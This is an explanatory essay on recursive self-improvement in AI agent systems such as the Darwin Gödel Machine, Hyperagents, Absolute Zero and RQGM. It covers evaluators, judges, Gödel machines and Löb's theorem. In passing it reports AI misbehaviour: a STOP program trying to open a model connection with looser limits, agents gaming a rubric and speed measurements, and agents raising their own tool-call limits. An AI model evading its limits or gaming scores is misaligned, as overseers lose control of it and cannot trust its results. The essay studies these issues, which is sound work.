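The third row matters most for RSI. In that version, the original agent does all the editing, so the agents it edits improve but the editor stays the same. It still achieved 19 of the full system's 30-point gain on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 points on Polyglot. The rest came from letting improved agents do the editing. Removing the archive reduced the gains far more than removing self-editing did.

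The compared runs had the same number of rounds but different costs. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, while the runs without self-editing or without an archive cost around $10,000 each. Zhang and colleagues respond that the version without self-editing made its gains early and then levelled off, so more money might not have helped it much. Three repeats of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the main result is unlikely to have been a fluke.

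The improvements also transferred unevenly to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the older Claude model used in the search, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5 per cent, compared with 19.0 for the starting agent. The best Polyglot agent had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini doing the exercises. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet it scored 33.3 per cent, compared with 32.0 for the starting agent, and the gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about as small. The Polyglot agent's harness seems to have compensated for weaknesses particular to o3-mini, although Zhang and colleagues take both sets of results as evidence that the improvements generalise.

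### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the overlap between its benchmark, which tests coding, and its method of improving itself, which is also coding. An agent that gets better at the benchmark should therefore get better at editing itself. This would not hold for an agent that wrote poetry, since writing better poems would not make it better at editing its own code. The system can't change the step in which o1 proposes what to work on.

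*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a successor with the same lead researcher, removes that step. Each *hyperagent* is one program containing a *task agent*, which does the work under test, and a *meta agent*, which edits the whole program, including itself. The first meta agent gets a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code. Later versions have to work out everything else about how to improve, such as what to record and which failures to study.

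Over 100 rounds, the meta agents added a tracker that compared scores across generations and a memory that stored explanations and plans. In one memory entry, an agent noted that its last change had made a paper reviewer accept 94 per cent of submissions and planned stricter criteria for the next version.

The researchers ran the system on two jobs at once. The agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and it wrote the scoring function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to walk during the search, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible. The table gives the median of five runs on held-out tests.

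| Version | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| First meta agent makes every edit | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0 to 0.71 in paper review overstates the improvement, because the starting agent scored zero for answering in the wrong format. Figures in one agent's notes suggest that about half the papers it was judging had been accepted, so random guessing would have scored about 0.5. A reviewer that people had designed for an earlier project scored 0.63. In the robot test, the evolved agents usually found that jumping works better than standing tall. The obvious scoring function, which simply rewards height, does not lead to jumping.

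The comparison with a fixed meta agent favours recursion more clearly for Hyperagents than for the earlier system, but the fixed version was a weak baseline. Its median score was zero on a yes-or-no question, which suggests that most of its runs never even corrected the format. When people wrote the proposal step for these two jobs, the results were close to those of Hyperagents, and the difference was not statistically significant. Hyperagents therefore matched hand-written guidance without anyone having to write it. On the full Polyglot benchmark, it rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, which is similar to the older system's gain.

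A run of this kind uses about 84 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), around 60 per cent of them for evaluation. Zhang and colleagues also used a measure called improvement@k to test whether the edited meta agents were better at making improvements in a new subject. They say their results don't yet establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

The four systems alter progressively more of the improver, but the evaluator stays fixed in all of them.

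| System | What changed during a run | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | The program being improved | Language models, search procedure, evaluator |
| STOP | The program that improves programs | Language model, tasks, scoring functions, number of rounds |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, prompts and way of working | Language models, proposal step, choice of parents, benchmarks, number of rounds |
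| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | Language models, evaluator, tasks, choice of parents, number of rounds |

### Why people keep the sandbox fixed

The tasks and scoring stayed the same for every version, so a reader can attribute the gap between 39 and 50 per cent to what the researchers changed, though luck, differences in cost or gaming of the score could also have contributed. The scores would be hard to compare if each version had set its own test.

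A fixed test also makes it easier to recover from a faulty version, because developers can restore an earlier one and rerun it under the original conditions. This requires having saved the earlier version, which the Darwin Gödel Machine does but STOP does not do by default. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive also records which agent produced which, so a person can trace a fault to the edit that introduced it and find the descendants that inherited it. However, restoring old code does not undo anything the faulty version did outside the sandbox.

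People can also know in advance when the run will end. Hyperagents gives its meta agent the number of rounds remaining, which the agent can plan around but can't increase. A developer can therefore cap the cost and schedule an inspection before starting another run. This is much harder if the system can extend its own budget. In STOP, at least one proposed program tried to create a new connection to the language model with looser limits than the one it had.

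### What limits progress

A benchmark of solvable tasks has a maximum score, and progress becomes hard to see well before a system reaches that score. Suppose an agent solves 190 of 200 tasks. No edit can add more than five percentage points, and solving one more task adds only half a point, which is easy to mistake for luck. The Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't allow an agent with a perfect score to become a parent, which makes sense because the benchmark could not show any improvement in its children.

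AlphaEvolve's tasks often have no such maximum, since a kernel can keep getting faster until it reaches the limits of the hardware. But a loop that rewards only speed does not select for code that is easier to maintain, however many rounds it runs.

Gains on the test may also fail to carry over to real use. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, says that in two years of building such systems it has seen self-modifications that passed benchmarks but failed in deployment. It gives no figures for how often this happened. People can write a better test, but then the loop depends on them for further progress.

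The fixed language model also limits improvement, separately from the test. After 80 rounds of self-editing, replacing the Claude model in the best SWE-bench agent raised its score by another 9.5 points. The starting agent did no better with the new model, so the gain also depended on the improved harness. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could rewrite its own training code and produce a new model. This would remove the limit set by the fixed model, but the benchmark would remain a limit.

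Selection by task score also limits how directly a loop can improve its improver. In Hyperagents, a better meta agent gains an advantage only if the programs it belongs to, or their descendants, score well on the tasks. A meta agent that edits well but is paired with a poor paper-reviewing agent might get few chances to edit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a related system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which addresses this by using the performance of all of an agent's descendants to guide the search. People still choose how to measure that performance and which benchmark to use.

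### Recursion or search

The sceptical view is that all of this is ordinary search. For decades, programmers have written software that varies programs, tests the variants and keeps the good ones. Language models propose far better changes than random variation does, because their proposals draw on the stated goal and on extensive knowledge of code. But neither the model that supplies this knowledge nor the procedure for choosing what to build on changes between rounds.

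The developers' descriptions give this view some support. Zelikman and colleagues say that STOP is not full RSI, because the language model doesn't change. Sakana AI lists the Darwin Gödel Machine as part of its RSI research, but it plans RSI itself for a later stage, when agents write and verify the code of their own underlying models. The distinction that Liu and colleagues draw between better agents and a better improver also supports the sceptics. AlphaEvolve's improver stays the same throughout a run. So does the improver in the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine where the starting agent made every edit, and that version achieved most of the gain.

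The opposing view is that a system can recursively improve itself even if its model stays the same, just as a scientist can make faster progress with better instruments. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines RSI as a process in which an AI system modifies itself, keeps the changes, and uses the changed system both for later tasks and for further modifications. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents both do this. An agent that has written itself a better editing tool uses that tool for its next edit, while a search program may only store a better answer.

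These two views overlap, because a search can also improve its own method. They differ on how much the improved method contributes. In the SWE-bench experiment, it contributed at most about a third of the gain, at more than twice the cost. This is evidence of weak recursion, from a task chosen because it tests largely the same skills that self-editing requires. Hyperagents shows a larger effect, but partly because its first meta agent was so crude.

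These systems can still count as recursive even though their sandbox is fixed. Zhang and colleagues argue in *Hyperagents* that every real system has some part it can't change, such as its hardware or its objective, so a definition that ruled out all such parts would never apply to anything. They see the choice of parents and the evaluation as the next parts to let the system edit. This could allow further improvement, but scores from round 1 and round 100 would no longer be directly comparable.

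## Changing the sandbox itself

Once an agent has outgrown a fixed sandbox, people can write a harder test or let the loop change its own sandbox as it runs. The second option saves people work but changes the conditions for measuring progress. The loop's gains and the comparisons it loses depend on which part it can change. The table below also includes the objective, which is what people want the evaluator to measure.

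| What the loop can change | What becomes possible | What no longer compares directly |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Problems that stay at the edge of the system's ability | Success rates from different rounds |
| Evaluator | Progress on work that has no ready-made test | Scores from different judges, even for the same work |
| Acceptance rule | Asking for more evidence late in a run, or keeping odd versions early on | Which versions the loop kept, since one rejected in round 1 might pass in round 50 |
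| Budget and permissions | Longer attempts and more tools | Scores that took different resources |
| Objective | Dropping a goal that no longer matters | Progress of any kind, unless people choose one goal for both versions |

People can usually recover a lost comparison by saving both versions of the system and running them on the same tasks, with the same judge and budget. But rerunning them can't determine what the objective should have been. It might show that the old version is better at chemistry and the new one at biology, but not which subject the system should have pursued.

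Changes to the budget are easy to overlook. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes RQGM, a system that evolves agents and their judges together and lets the agents edit several of their own limits. The first coding agent could make at most 16 tool calls per task. The best agents on Polyglot came from two lines of edits, and the first edit in each line raised this limit, to 40 calls in one and 24 in the other. Some of their gain over the first agent may therefore have come from longer attempts. The agents could not change the total number of evaluations or the spending cap on each one.

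### Tasks that a model sets for itself

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a language model on problems that the model wrote itself. Each problem has three pieces: a short program, an input and the resulting output. If the program doubles a number and adds one, for example, the input 3 gives the output 7. Hiding one piece makes a puzzle. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a known output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. One round goes as follows:

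1. The model reads a few of its earlier problems and writes a new one that differs from them.
2. A code executor, which is ordinary software for running programs, runs the new program. It rejects programs that crash, use certain forbidden packages or give different outputs on two runs. If the program passes, its actual output becomes the answer key.
3. The same model attempts the problem several times. Its success rate determines the reward for having written the problem.
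4. The model's answers to the round's problems earn a second reward, and the executor checks whether they are right.
5. Training adjusts the weights using both rewards.

If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for writing a problem is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, the reward for that problem is 0.25. If it solves the problem twice, the reward is 0.75, and if it always or never solves it, the reward is 0. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the reward is highest, at 0.875, for a problem that the model solves only once in eight attempts. The reward for an answer is 1 if it is correct, −0.5 if it is wrong, and −1 if it is badly formatted.

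The loop began with a single trivial program that returned its input unchanged. The main test used Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a small coding model from Alibaba. Its average on three coding benchmarks rose from 56.6 to 61.6, and its average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it was trained only on its own coding puzzles. Its overall average was 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best comparable model trained on human-chosen problems.

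But that rival had started from the general version of Qwen, and Absolute Zero reached only about 46.8 from the same starting point. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, human-chosen problems also gave a slightly larger gain than self-made ones, 4.5 points compared with 3.2. The experiment shows that self-made problems can replace human ones in this kind of training, but not that they are generally better. All the models had already been trained on large amounts of human text, and all are small and old by current standards. Larger models in the Qwen coding family gained more: 5.7 points with 3 billion weights, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

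The success rate inside the loop would not have shown any of this. A model that solves half its problems at step 10 and half at step 200 may have improved a great deal or not at all, because the problems have changed. Zhao and colleagues could measure progress only with outside benchmarks that stayed the same.

The executor stayed the same too, as did the reward formulas and the three kinds of puzzle. In Absolute Zero, people give up control of the questions but keep a reliable way of checking the answers. The check has small gaps. For instance, a program that returns the result of a coin toss has a 50 per cent chance of giving the same output twice and passing as predictable. The check also covers only correctness, so nothing in the reward discouraged the worrying passages of reasoning that Llama occasionally wrote during training.

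People can also change the tasks on a timetable. In one RQGM experiment, agents did the robot-training task from *Hyperagents*, with walking as the task during the search and jumping as the final test. Iacob and colleagues added obstacles to the walking task after 20 evaluations and wider ones after 50. The average score was 0.365, compared with 0.306 when the walking task never changed. All five searches with the added obstacles produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of five without them. The comparison is fair because both groups faced the same final test, but five searches per group is a small sample.

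### Judges that evolve

A code executor cannot decide whether a research paper is good, so a loop that writes papers needs a judge, and a judge that never changes can stop being useful. *Who evaluates the evaluator* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), a blog post about RQGM, reports that the researchers' searches stalled under a fixed evaluator once every candidate looked about equally good. In one such run, the judge eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, although it was right about only 78 per cent of the human-written papers with known decisions.

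RQGM replaces judges in stages:

1. It freezes the current judge for a period called an *epoch*. Within the epoch, every agent faces the same standard.
2. Meanwhile, edits to the system's code produce rival judges as well as new agents.
3. At a checkpoint, the system compares the current judge with its rivals on an external anchor, such as 100 papers for which it knows whether reviewers accepted them. The current judge stays unless a rival scores higher.
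4. If a rival wins, the system deletes every score that depended on the old judge and marks agents again when the search returns to them.

The comparison uses a cautious estimate of accuracy, which the judge's true accuracy has a 95 per cent chance of exceeding, given the results so far. Suppose a rival gets 9 of 10 cases right and the current judge gets 80 of 100. The rival's raw score is higher, but its cautious estimate is about 0.64, compared with 0.73 for the current judge, so the rival does not replace it.

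Deleting the old scores mattered. In a control run that kept them, replacing the judge hardly changed the ranking of agents. Deletion also means that each replacement requires a lot of re-marking, so RQGM doubles the interval between checkpoints each time. This keeps the total re-marking proportional to the size of the search.

The largest reported gain is in paper writing. Four AI reviewers accepted an average of 38.8 per cent of the papers from an RQGM writer, compared with 21.8 per cent for a version of Hyperagents with fixed judges and a similar search cost. One of the four reviewers had evolved inside RQGM. Excluding that reviewer, the averages are 42.0 and 25.7 per cent, so the gain does not depend on it. But no human expert read the papers, and the four reviewers' acceptance rates for the same 100 RQGM papers ranged from 2 to 81 per cent.

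In proof writing, including the grader that had evolved alongside the RQGM agent did change which system scored higher. With that grader, the best RQGM agent averaged 4.33 out of 7 and a hand-built pipeline averaged 4.07. Without it, the agent averaged 4.03 and the pipeline 4.08.

The coding results are better grounded, because tests decide whether the code works, but the differences are small. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, the RQGM agent passed 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1 per cent) and the agent from the fixed-judge search passed 21 (75.0 per cent). On Polyglot the scores were 71.7 and 69.9 per cent, a difference of three tasks in 166.

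Better judging probably did not produce the DeepSWE gain either. The system changed its code reviewer 11 times, and the reviewer's score on the anchor rose from 0.03 to 0.48. But every reviewer before the last accepted nearly all the code it saw, whether or not the code worked, and the search had found its best coding agent before the last reviewer was introduced. Working on a reviewer may have helped in another way, since 83 per cent of the accepted code changes affected parts that the coder and reviewer shared. The last reviewer could distinguish working code from broken code, but not well. On code that earlier reviewers had also judged, it accepted 19 per cent of the failing changes, down from 85 per cent, but only 47 per cent of the working ones, down from 89 per cent.

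*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Double Ratchet, a system meant for work that has no reliable measure of quality. It builds a metric from small detectors, each looking for one kind of fault, and evolves the metric alongside the skills an agent saves. The search favours metrics that agree with ten reference items, and it also uses the consensus among metrics on unmarked outputs. A separate reference set is kept out of the search and serves as an audit.

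Ten items alone are too few to show which metric is accurate. A metric that is right 80 per cent of the time has about an 11 per cent chance of getting all ten right, so if the search tried 100 such metrics, about 11 would look perfect. The consensus and the audit provide some protection against this.

The researchers compared Double Ratchet, which uses an evolved metric, with the same skill-learning loop driven by correct answers or by the best rubric available. On held-out tests of code generation, database queries and report writing, Double Ratchet achieved 88 to 110 per cent of that loop's gain.

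Without the safeguards based on the reference items, the metric degenerated into a detector that found nothing useful. Even with the safeguards, the agent developed skills that gamed the report-writing rubric. An independent judge exposed the problem, and adding one detector fixed it. A judge that took account of the task then preferred the new reports to the originals in 77 per cent of the pairs where it had a preference.

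### Who approves the new judge?

When a loop replaces its judge, something has to establish that the new judge is better. If another judge does this, that judge needs checking too, and so on. In practice the checking has to stop somewhere, and the obvious places are the old judge, an external anchor, or people.

**The old judge approves.** This needs no new data. But a judge that checks its replacement by comparing verdicts will count every correction as a mistake. If the old judge wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year, it will mark down a replacement that gets this right. Small permitted changes can also add up. Suppose each new judge agrees with the previous one on 95 per cent of cases, and the disagreements are independent. The share of cases on which no judge has changed the verdict after ten replacements is

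$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

Agreement with the first judge has therefore fallen to about 60 per cent, even though every replacement passed a 95 per cent test. After 20 replacements, agreement is about 36 per cent.

The exact level of agreement after ten replacements depends on the assumptions. If the only verdicts are pass and fail, some cases will flip back to the original verdict, and agreement will be about 67 per cent. If each judge is slightly more lenient than the last and changes the verdict on a different 5 per cent of cases, agreement will be 50 per cent. If the judges keep disagreeing over the same few hard cases, agreement may hardly fall.

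Comparing every new judge with the first one prevents this drift. If each must agree with the first on at least 95 per cent of cases, agreement can't fall below that, however many times the judge is replaced. But the rule also preserves the first judge's mistakes. If the first judge was wrong on 20 per cent of cases, no permitted successor can be right on more than 85 per cent.

**Changes are approved using an external anchor.** Comparing the judge with known correct answers prevents drift without preserving the first judge's mistakes. It can also reveal unintended changes. A company that supplies an AI judge may update it without notice, so a falling score could mean that the system has got worse or that the judge has got stricter. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes regularly giving the judge a fixed set of items that people have already marked. Since the items and human marks stay the same,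 a shift in the judge's scores on them means the judge has changed.

An anchor can also test a rubric rather than a judge. *SkillCoach* (2026) compared an original rubric with its evolved version on 50 test cases, using a fixed human account of the steps and skills each task required. The evolved rubric did better on all four measures. But an AI judge made the comparison, so even with the human reference, trusting the result requires trusting a model.

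The DeepSWE reviewers show one weakness of anchors. A rule that promotes the best available judge guarantees only that the new judge scores better on the anchor than the previous one, which may have been nearly useless. Adding a minimum score would be sensible.

The anchor's size also limits how many times a judge can be replaced. If each comparison uses the whole anchor, every new judge must get at least one more item right than the last, so an anchor of 100 equally weighted items allows at most 100 replacements. The search may overfit to those items long before it reaches that limit. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a good anchor restricts judges to what it can measure, and that judges can drift if the anchor is weak or biased.

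Their own anchor for papers had such a gap, because it contained only human-written papers. The reviewer from the fixed-judge search accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human ones. RQGM therefore collected the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded the next reviewers for rejecting them. The new score was

$$Q = \tfrac{1}{2}p_{+} + \tfrac{1}{4}p_{-} + \tfrac{1}{4}r,$$

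where $p_{+}$ and $p_{-}$ are the reviewer's accuracy on good and weak human papers, and *r* is the share of the collected AI papers that it rejects. The resulting reviewer accepted 32 per cent of human papers and around 30 per cent of AI ones. Its accuracy on human papers was 80 per cent, down from 84.

This changes the objective as well as the reviewer. Nobody had established that the collected papers deserved rejection. Equal acceptance rates are fair if the two groups of papers are equally good, but without human scores for the AI papers, it is unclear whether the new reviewer corrects a bias or introduces one.

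**People approve.** People can consider reasons that no anchor contains, such as a new kind of paper or a test that has gone out of date. But they also need a standard, and they don't always share one, as the disagreements among the *TASTE* researchers showed. Their judgments can also drift if they compare each new judge only with the last. Asking them to re-mark some of the original cases occasionally would reveal this.

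An anchor seems the best of the three for routine replacements, because it stays fixed and takes little effort to reuse. People still have to choose the anchor and decide when it no longer covers the work. When they change it, they can score the judges on both the old and new versions for a while, to at least see what the change did. None of this proves the final standard is correct.

### Requiring a proof

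The old standard can demand much more than 95 per cent agreement. The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, demands a proof. *Gödel Machines* describes a program that starts with an ordinary problem solver, a goal in the form of a utility function, and axioms describing its hardware, its own code and what is known about its surroundings. A proof searcher works through possible proofs. The machine switches to a new program, *p*, once it proves that

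$$E[u \mid \text{switch to } p \text{ now}] > E[u \mid \text{keep searching}].$$

Here *u* is utility as the machine currently measures it, and *E* is its expected value. The right-hand side includes everything the machine might find by searching longer, so a proof shows that switching now has higher expected utility than continuing to search. Schmidhuber therefore calls each change globally optimal. The machine may rewrite any part of itself. *2006* (2007) explains that it could even remove its proof searcher if it first proved that doing so was useful.

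This strict form of approval rules out gradual drift, because each change has to be better by the measure in force when the machine makes it. It doesn't correct a measure that was wrong from the start. A Gödel machine whose utility function rewarded a short reading on a faulty timer could prove that exploiting the fault was an improvement. It would usually also have reason to reject a corrected utility function, since a successor with a different goal would tend to score worse on the old function.

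The larger practical problem is that such proofs are rarely available. To prove that a new harness will make a coding agent more useful, the machine would need axioms describing how the language model responds to any prompt and what tasks users will bring, and no one has these. Better theorem provers would make proofs easier to find, but they cannot supply missing facts about the world. A change that does the same calculation in fewer steps is more likely to be provable, because the proof can rely only on facts about the program.

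Improvement is also undecidable in general, as Zhang and colleagues prove in their work on introspection. No procedure can correctly determine, for every possible rewrite, whether it is an improvement. Suppose a rewrite first runs some calculation and becomes a better problem solver only if the calculation finishes. Judging every such rewrite would require knowing which calculations finish, and Alan Turing showed that no program can always determine that. Particular improvements may still be provable, but a machine that accepts only proven improvements will miss some good changes.

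*Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) replies that if no provably useful rewrite exists, humans will not find one either. This is reasonable if it means that people cannot prove what is unprovable from the same axioms. But people often adopt changes without proof, by trying them and measuring the results. Systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine do the same, which makes many more changes possible but gives a weaker guarantee that each one is useful.

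### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Even a machine with excellent axioms would have trouble approving a successor that reasons as it does. Suppose the machine acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it tries to build a successor that uses the same rule and proof system. It can't check the successor's future actions one by one. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the machine has to affirm in advance that any action the successor judges safe will be safe.

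Let □φ mean "the proof system proves φ". The machine then needs to prove □φ → φ, or "if the system proves φ, then φ is true", for every statement φ that the successor might rely on. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that a proof system of the usual kind can prove this only for statements that it can already prove. The argument is short:

1. Suppose the system proves □φ → φ.
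2. Using the kind of self-reference that Gödel introduced, construct a sentence ψ that is equivalent to □ψ → φ.
3. If the system proves ψ, it also proves □ψ → φ. It can check its own proof of ψ as well, so it proves □ψ. Together these give φ. The system can carry out this reasoning about itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
4. Steps 1 and 3 give □ψ → φ. This is equivalent to ψ, so the system has now proved ψ.
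5. It can therefore prove □ψ, and step 4 then gives φ.

A system that trusted itself about "2 + 2 = 5" would therefore prove that 2 + 2 = 5. If it trusted itself about every statement, it would prove every statement, so its proofs would be worthless.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to AI in 2013. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarises their set-up as a sequence of agents, each of which must prove that creating the next one will achieve a fixed goal. The difficulty of proving this became known as the *Löbian obstacle*. One way round it is to give each successor a weaker proof system, which the stronger one can prove sound. But then each generation can prove less than the one before, which defeats the purpose of self-improvement.

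Others have tried to change what trust requires. *Paradoxes of rational agency* replaces truth with a weaker notion, assertibility, and suggests limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite, which in effect keeps part of the sandbox fixed. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the obstacle to standard assumptions about knowledge and belief, which are inconsistent for agents that can reason about themselves. It offers two logics that give up some of these assumptions so that an agent can reason about itself without contradiction.

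*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers replacing proof with a heuristic estimator, which would weigh arguments and revise its estimates when better arguments appeared. The estimator could then become more confident in a claim after learning that a good argument for it exists, even before seeing the argument. Löb's theorem does not seem to apply to this kind of trust, because the estimator never treats the claim as certain. The paper presents such self-trust as plausible but does not prove that it works.

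The obstacle matters most to someone who wants a guarantee for an unlimited series of successors. It does not show that self-improvement is impossible. Löb's theorem does not stop a loop that accepts a successor for passing 950 of 1,000 tests, because that loop does not require certainty. The successor may still fail in a situation the tests left out.

### How far public systems have gone

The survey by Chen and colleagues includes 318 papers on improving evaluators, 82 per cent of them from 2026. Much less of the literature covers systems that change their own evaluators with no person reviewing the result. Chen and colleagues consider this the most consequential combination in their scheme, because the system would be rewriting its own definition of "better". It is also where bounded self-refinement becomes open-ended RSI.

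Liu and colleagues use the term *evolving feedback* for mechanisms that keep revising how they produce feedback and what criteria they apply. The term covers both partial and complete changes. The three public examples here are partial, and none can replace its own anchor. Absolute Zero changes its tasks but keeps the same executor, while Double Ratchet changes its metric but keeps the same reference items. RQGM changes the most, revising its judges, some of the agents' limits and, through the collected AI papers, part of what it rewards in a judge. People still fixed its anchor data, its rule for replacing judges, its checkpoints and its total budget.

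There is little evidence about what would happen if one could. The degenerate metric in Double Ratchet is a bad sign, but it comes from one design with a very small reference set. Long runs are also scarce. In July 2026 Iacob and colleagues described their results as early and based on short searches, and said they had not yet tested at scale whether the benefit compounds over many generations of judges. Their later DeepSWE run was larger, but it found its best coding agent after three changes of reviewer and no better one over the next eight.

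The published literature may also understate what exists. Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders can see the work of leading laboratories only through what those laboratories publish, so the most advanced systems are the most likely to be missing.

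## Testing whether a system has become better at improving

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe an eight-day run in which their system, AIDE², proposed 99 rewrites of an AI research agent and kept seven. The agent's grade on a set of research tasks rose from 0.703 to 0.778, although every version had the same spending limit. On four benchmarks not used to select rewrites, the final agent beat the original and at least matched an agent that engineers at the company Weco AI had developed over two years. On a separate set of programming tasks, the share on which the agent gamed its speed measurement fell from 55 to 32 per cent.

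None of this shows that anything became better at making improvements. Weco's human-built agent proposed all the rewrites, and it stayed the same throughout. Liu and colleagues point out that a process can keep producing better agents while using a fixed strategy to update them. A fixed improver can find gains for a long time if there is a lot to fix.

### Comparing the old improver with the new one

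To find out whether an improver has got better, an experimenter has to run it against its predecessor:

1. Take the old improver and the new one. Use the same language model in both, unless the model is the thing that changed.
2. Start both from the same system. A weaker starting system has easier faults to fix, which would flatter whichever improver received it.
3. Give both the same budget of money, computing, time and test runs.
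4. Score the systems they produce on held-out tasks.
5. Repeat the whole comparison several times, because one lucky edit can decide a run.
6. Add up what it cost to make the new improver.

Let $I(X, B)$ be the system that improver *I* produces from system *X* with budget *B*. The new improver's advantage is then

$$A = E\big[V(I_{\text{new}}(X,B))\big] - E\big[V(I_{\text{old}}(X,B))\big],$$

where *V* is the held-out score and *E* is the average over repeated runs. If *A* is above zero, the new improver is better, at least from this starting point and on this budget.

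The last step is to check whether the new improver was worth making. Suppose a round of improvement costs $1,000, and the old improver gains 2 points per round while the new one gains 3. If the new improver cost $5,000 to make, then $15,000 covers either making it and running it for ten rounds or running the old one for fifteen. Both options gain 30 points, so the new improver is worth making only if people use it for more than ten rounds.

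Reading the new improver's code can't replace the comparison. The final agent in AIDE² contains a rule meant to stop it from choosing a solution that scored high by luck. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule over the held-out runs and found that it never changed the agent's choice.

### Improvement@k

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues measure an improver's skill with a number called *improvement@k*, or imp@k. They freeze the meta agent *M*, which does the editing, and let it produce up to *k* new versions of a task agent *A*. They pick the version with the best score on a validation set, call it $A^*$, and compare it with the original on separate test tasks:

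$$\text{imp@}k(M, A) = V_{\text{test}}(A^*) - V_{\text{test}}(A)$$

Freezing *M* matters because a meta agent that could edit itself might improve during the test. The result would then reflect both its initial skill and the skill it gained.

The researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot training and tested them on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They also transferred the two halves of each hyperagent separately. The table gives the median of five runs, with 50 new versions in each.

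| Meta agent | Task agent at the start | imp@50 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.000 | 0.000 to 0.130 |
| Original | Evolved | 0.100 | 0.000 to 0.560 |
| Evolved | Original | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

The evolved editor produced nearly all the benefit, in a subject it had never worked on. This is good evidence that the meta agents had learned something general about improving agents.

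As in the paper-review test, the score probably overstates the benefit, because the original task agent answered in the wrong format and the original meta agent usually failed to fix this within 50 attempts.

A longer experiment supports this reading. Over 200 rounds with self-editing allowed, hyperagents that started from the evolved versions reached 0.640, and those that started from the original reached 0.610. The difference was not statistically significant. So the evolved meta agents had a head start, but the experiment doesn't show that they could reach a higher final score. The head start also required an earlier run of 100 rounds to produce each evolved version.

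### Judging an agent by its descendants

A system that keeps an archive of agents has to choose which one to edit next. The Darwin Gödel Machine is more likely to choose agents that score well. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's score predicts how good its descendants will be, and found that it often doesn't.

Their measure takes in a whole *clade*, which is an agent together with all its descendants. The *clade-metaproductivity* (CMP) of agent *a* is the score they expect from the best member of its clade when the search ends:

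$$\text{CMP}(a) = E\Big[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\Big]$$

Here $C(a)$ is the clade at the end of the search, and $U(a')$ is an agent's success rate on the tasks. Nobody can know this value in advance, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from the tests so far:

$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed by the clade}}{\text{tests taken by the clade}}$$

Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests and its three children pass 10, 9 and 9. Agent B passes 8, and its children pass 14, 15 and 13. A's clade, which includes A and its children, has passed 40 of 80 tests, and B's has passed 50 of 80, so the estimates are 0.50 and 0.625. The system is more likely to edit B next, even though A itself scored higher than B.

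Wang and colleagues checked how closely different measures for guiding the search matched the long-term success of a lineage. For two earlier systems that relied on an agent's own benchmark performance, the correlation was between 0.27 and 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the clade estimate, it was 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot. Some of that lead is to be expected, because the estimate already includes results from the descendants whose success it is supposed to predict. But using the clade estimate also led to a better search. The best agent scored 56.7 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 53.3 per cent for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which used 2.38 times as much processor time.

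Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with the exact CMP could make the same choices as a Gödel machine, which accepts only changes it can prove useful. The proof assumes, among other things, that only the final agent matters and that tests are repeatable, and it does not cover a system that uses the estimate instead of the exact CMP.

A productive lineage is ambiguous evidence of recursion. The agent that started it may be a good editor, or it may be easy to improve, like a badly organised program with a sound design. Each agent in the Huxley-Gödel Machine edits itself, so CMP combines the two qualities. The *Hyperagents* experiment could separate them because it transferred the editor without the agent it had been editing.

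### Two direct comparisons

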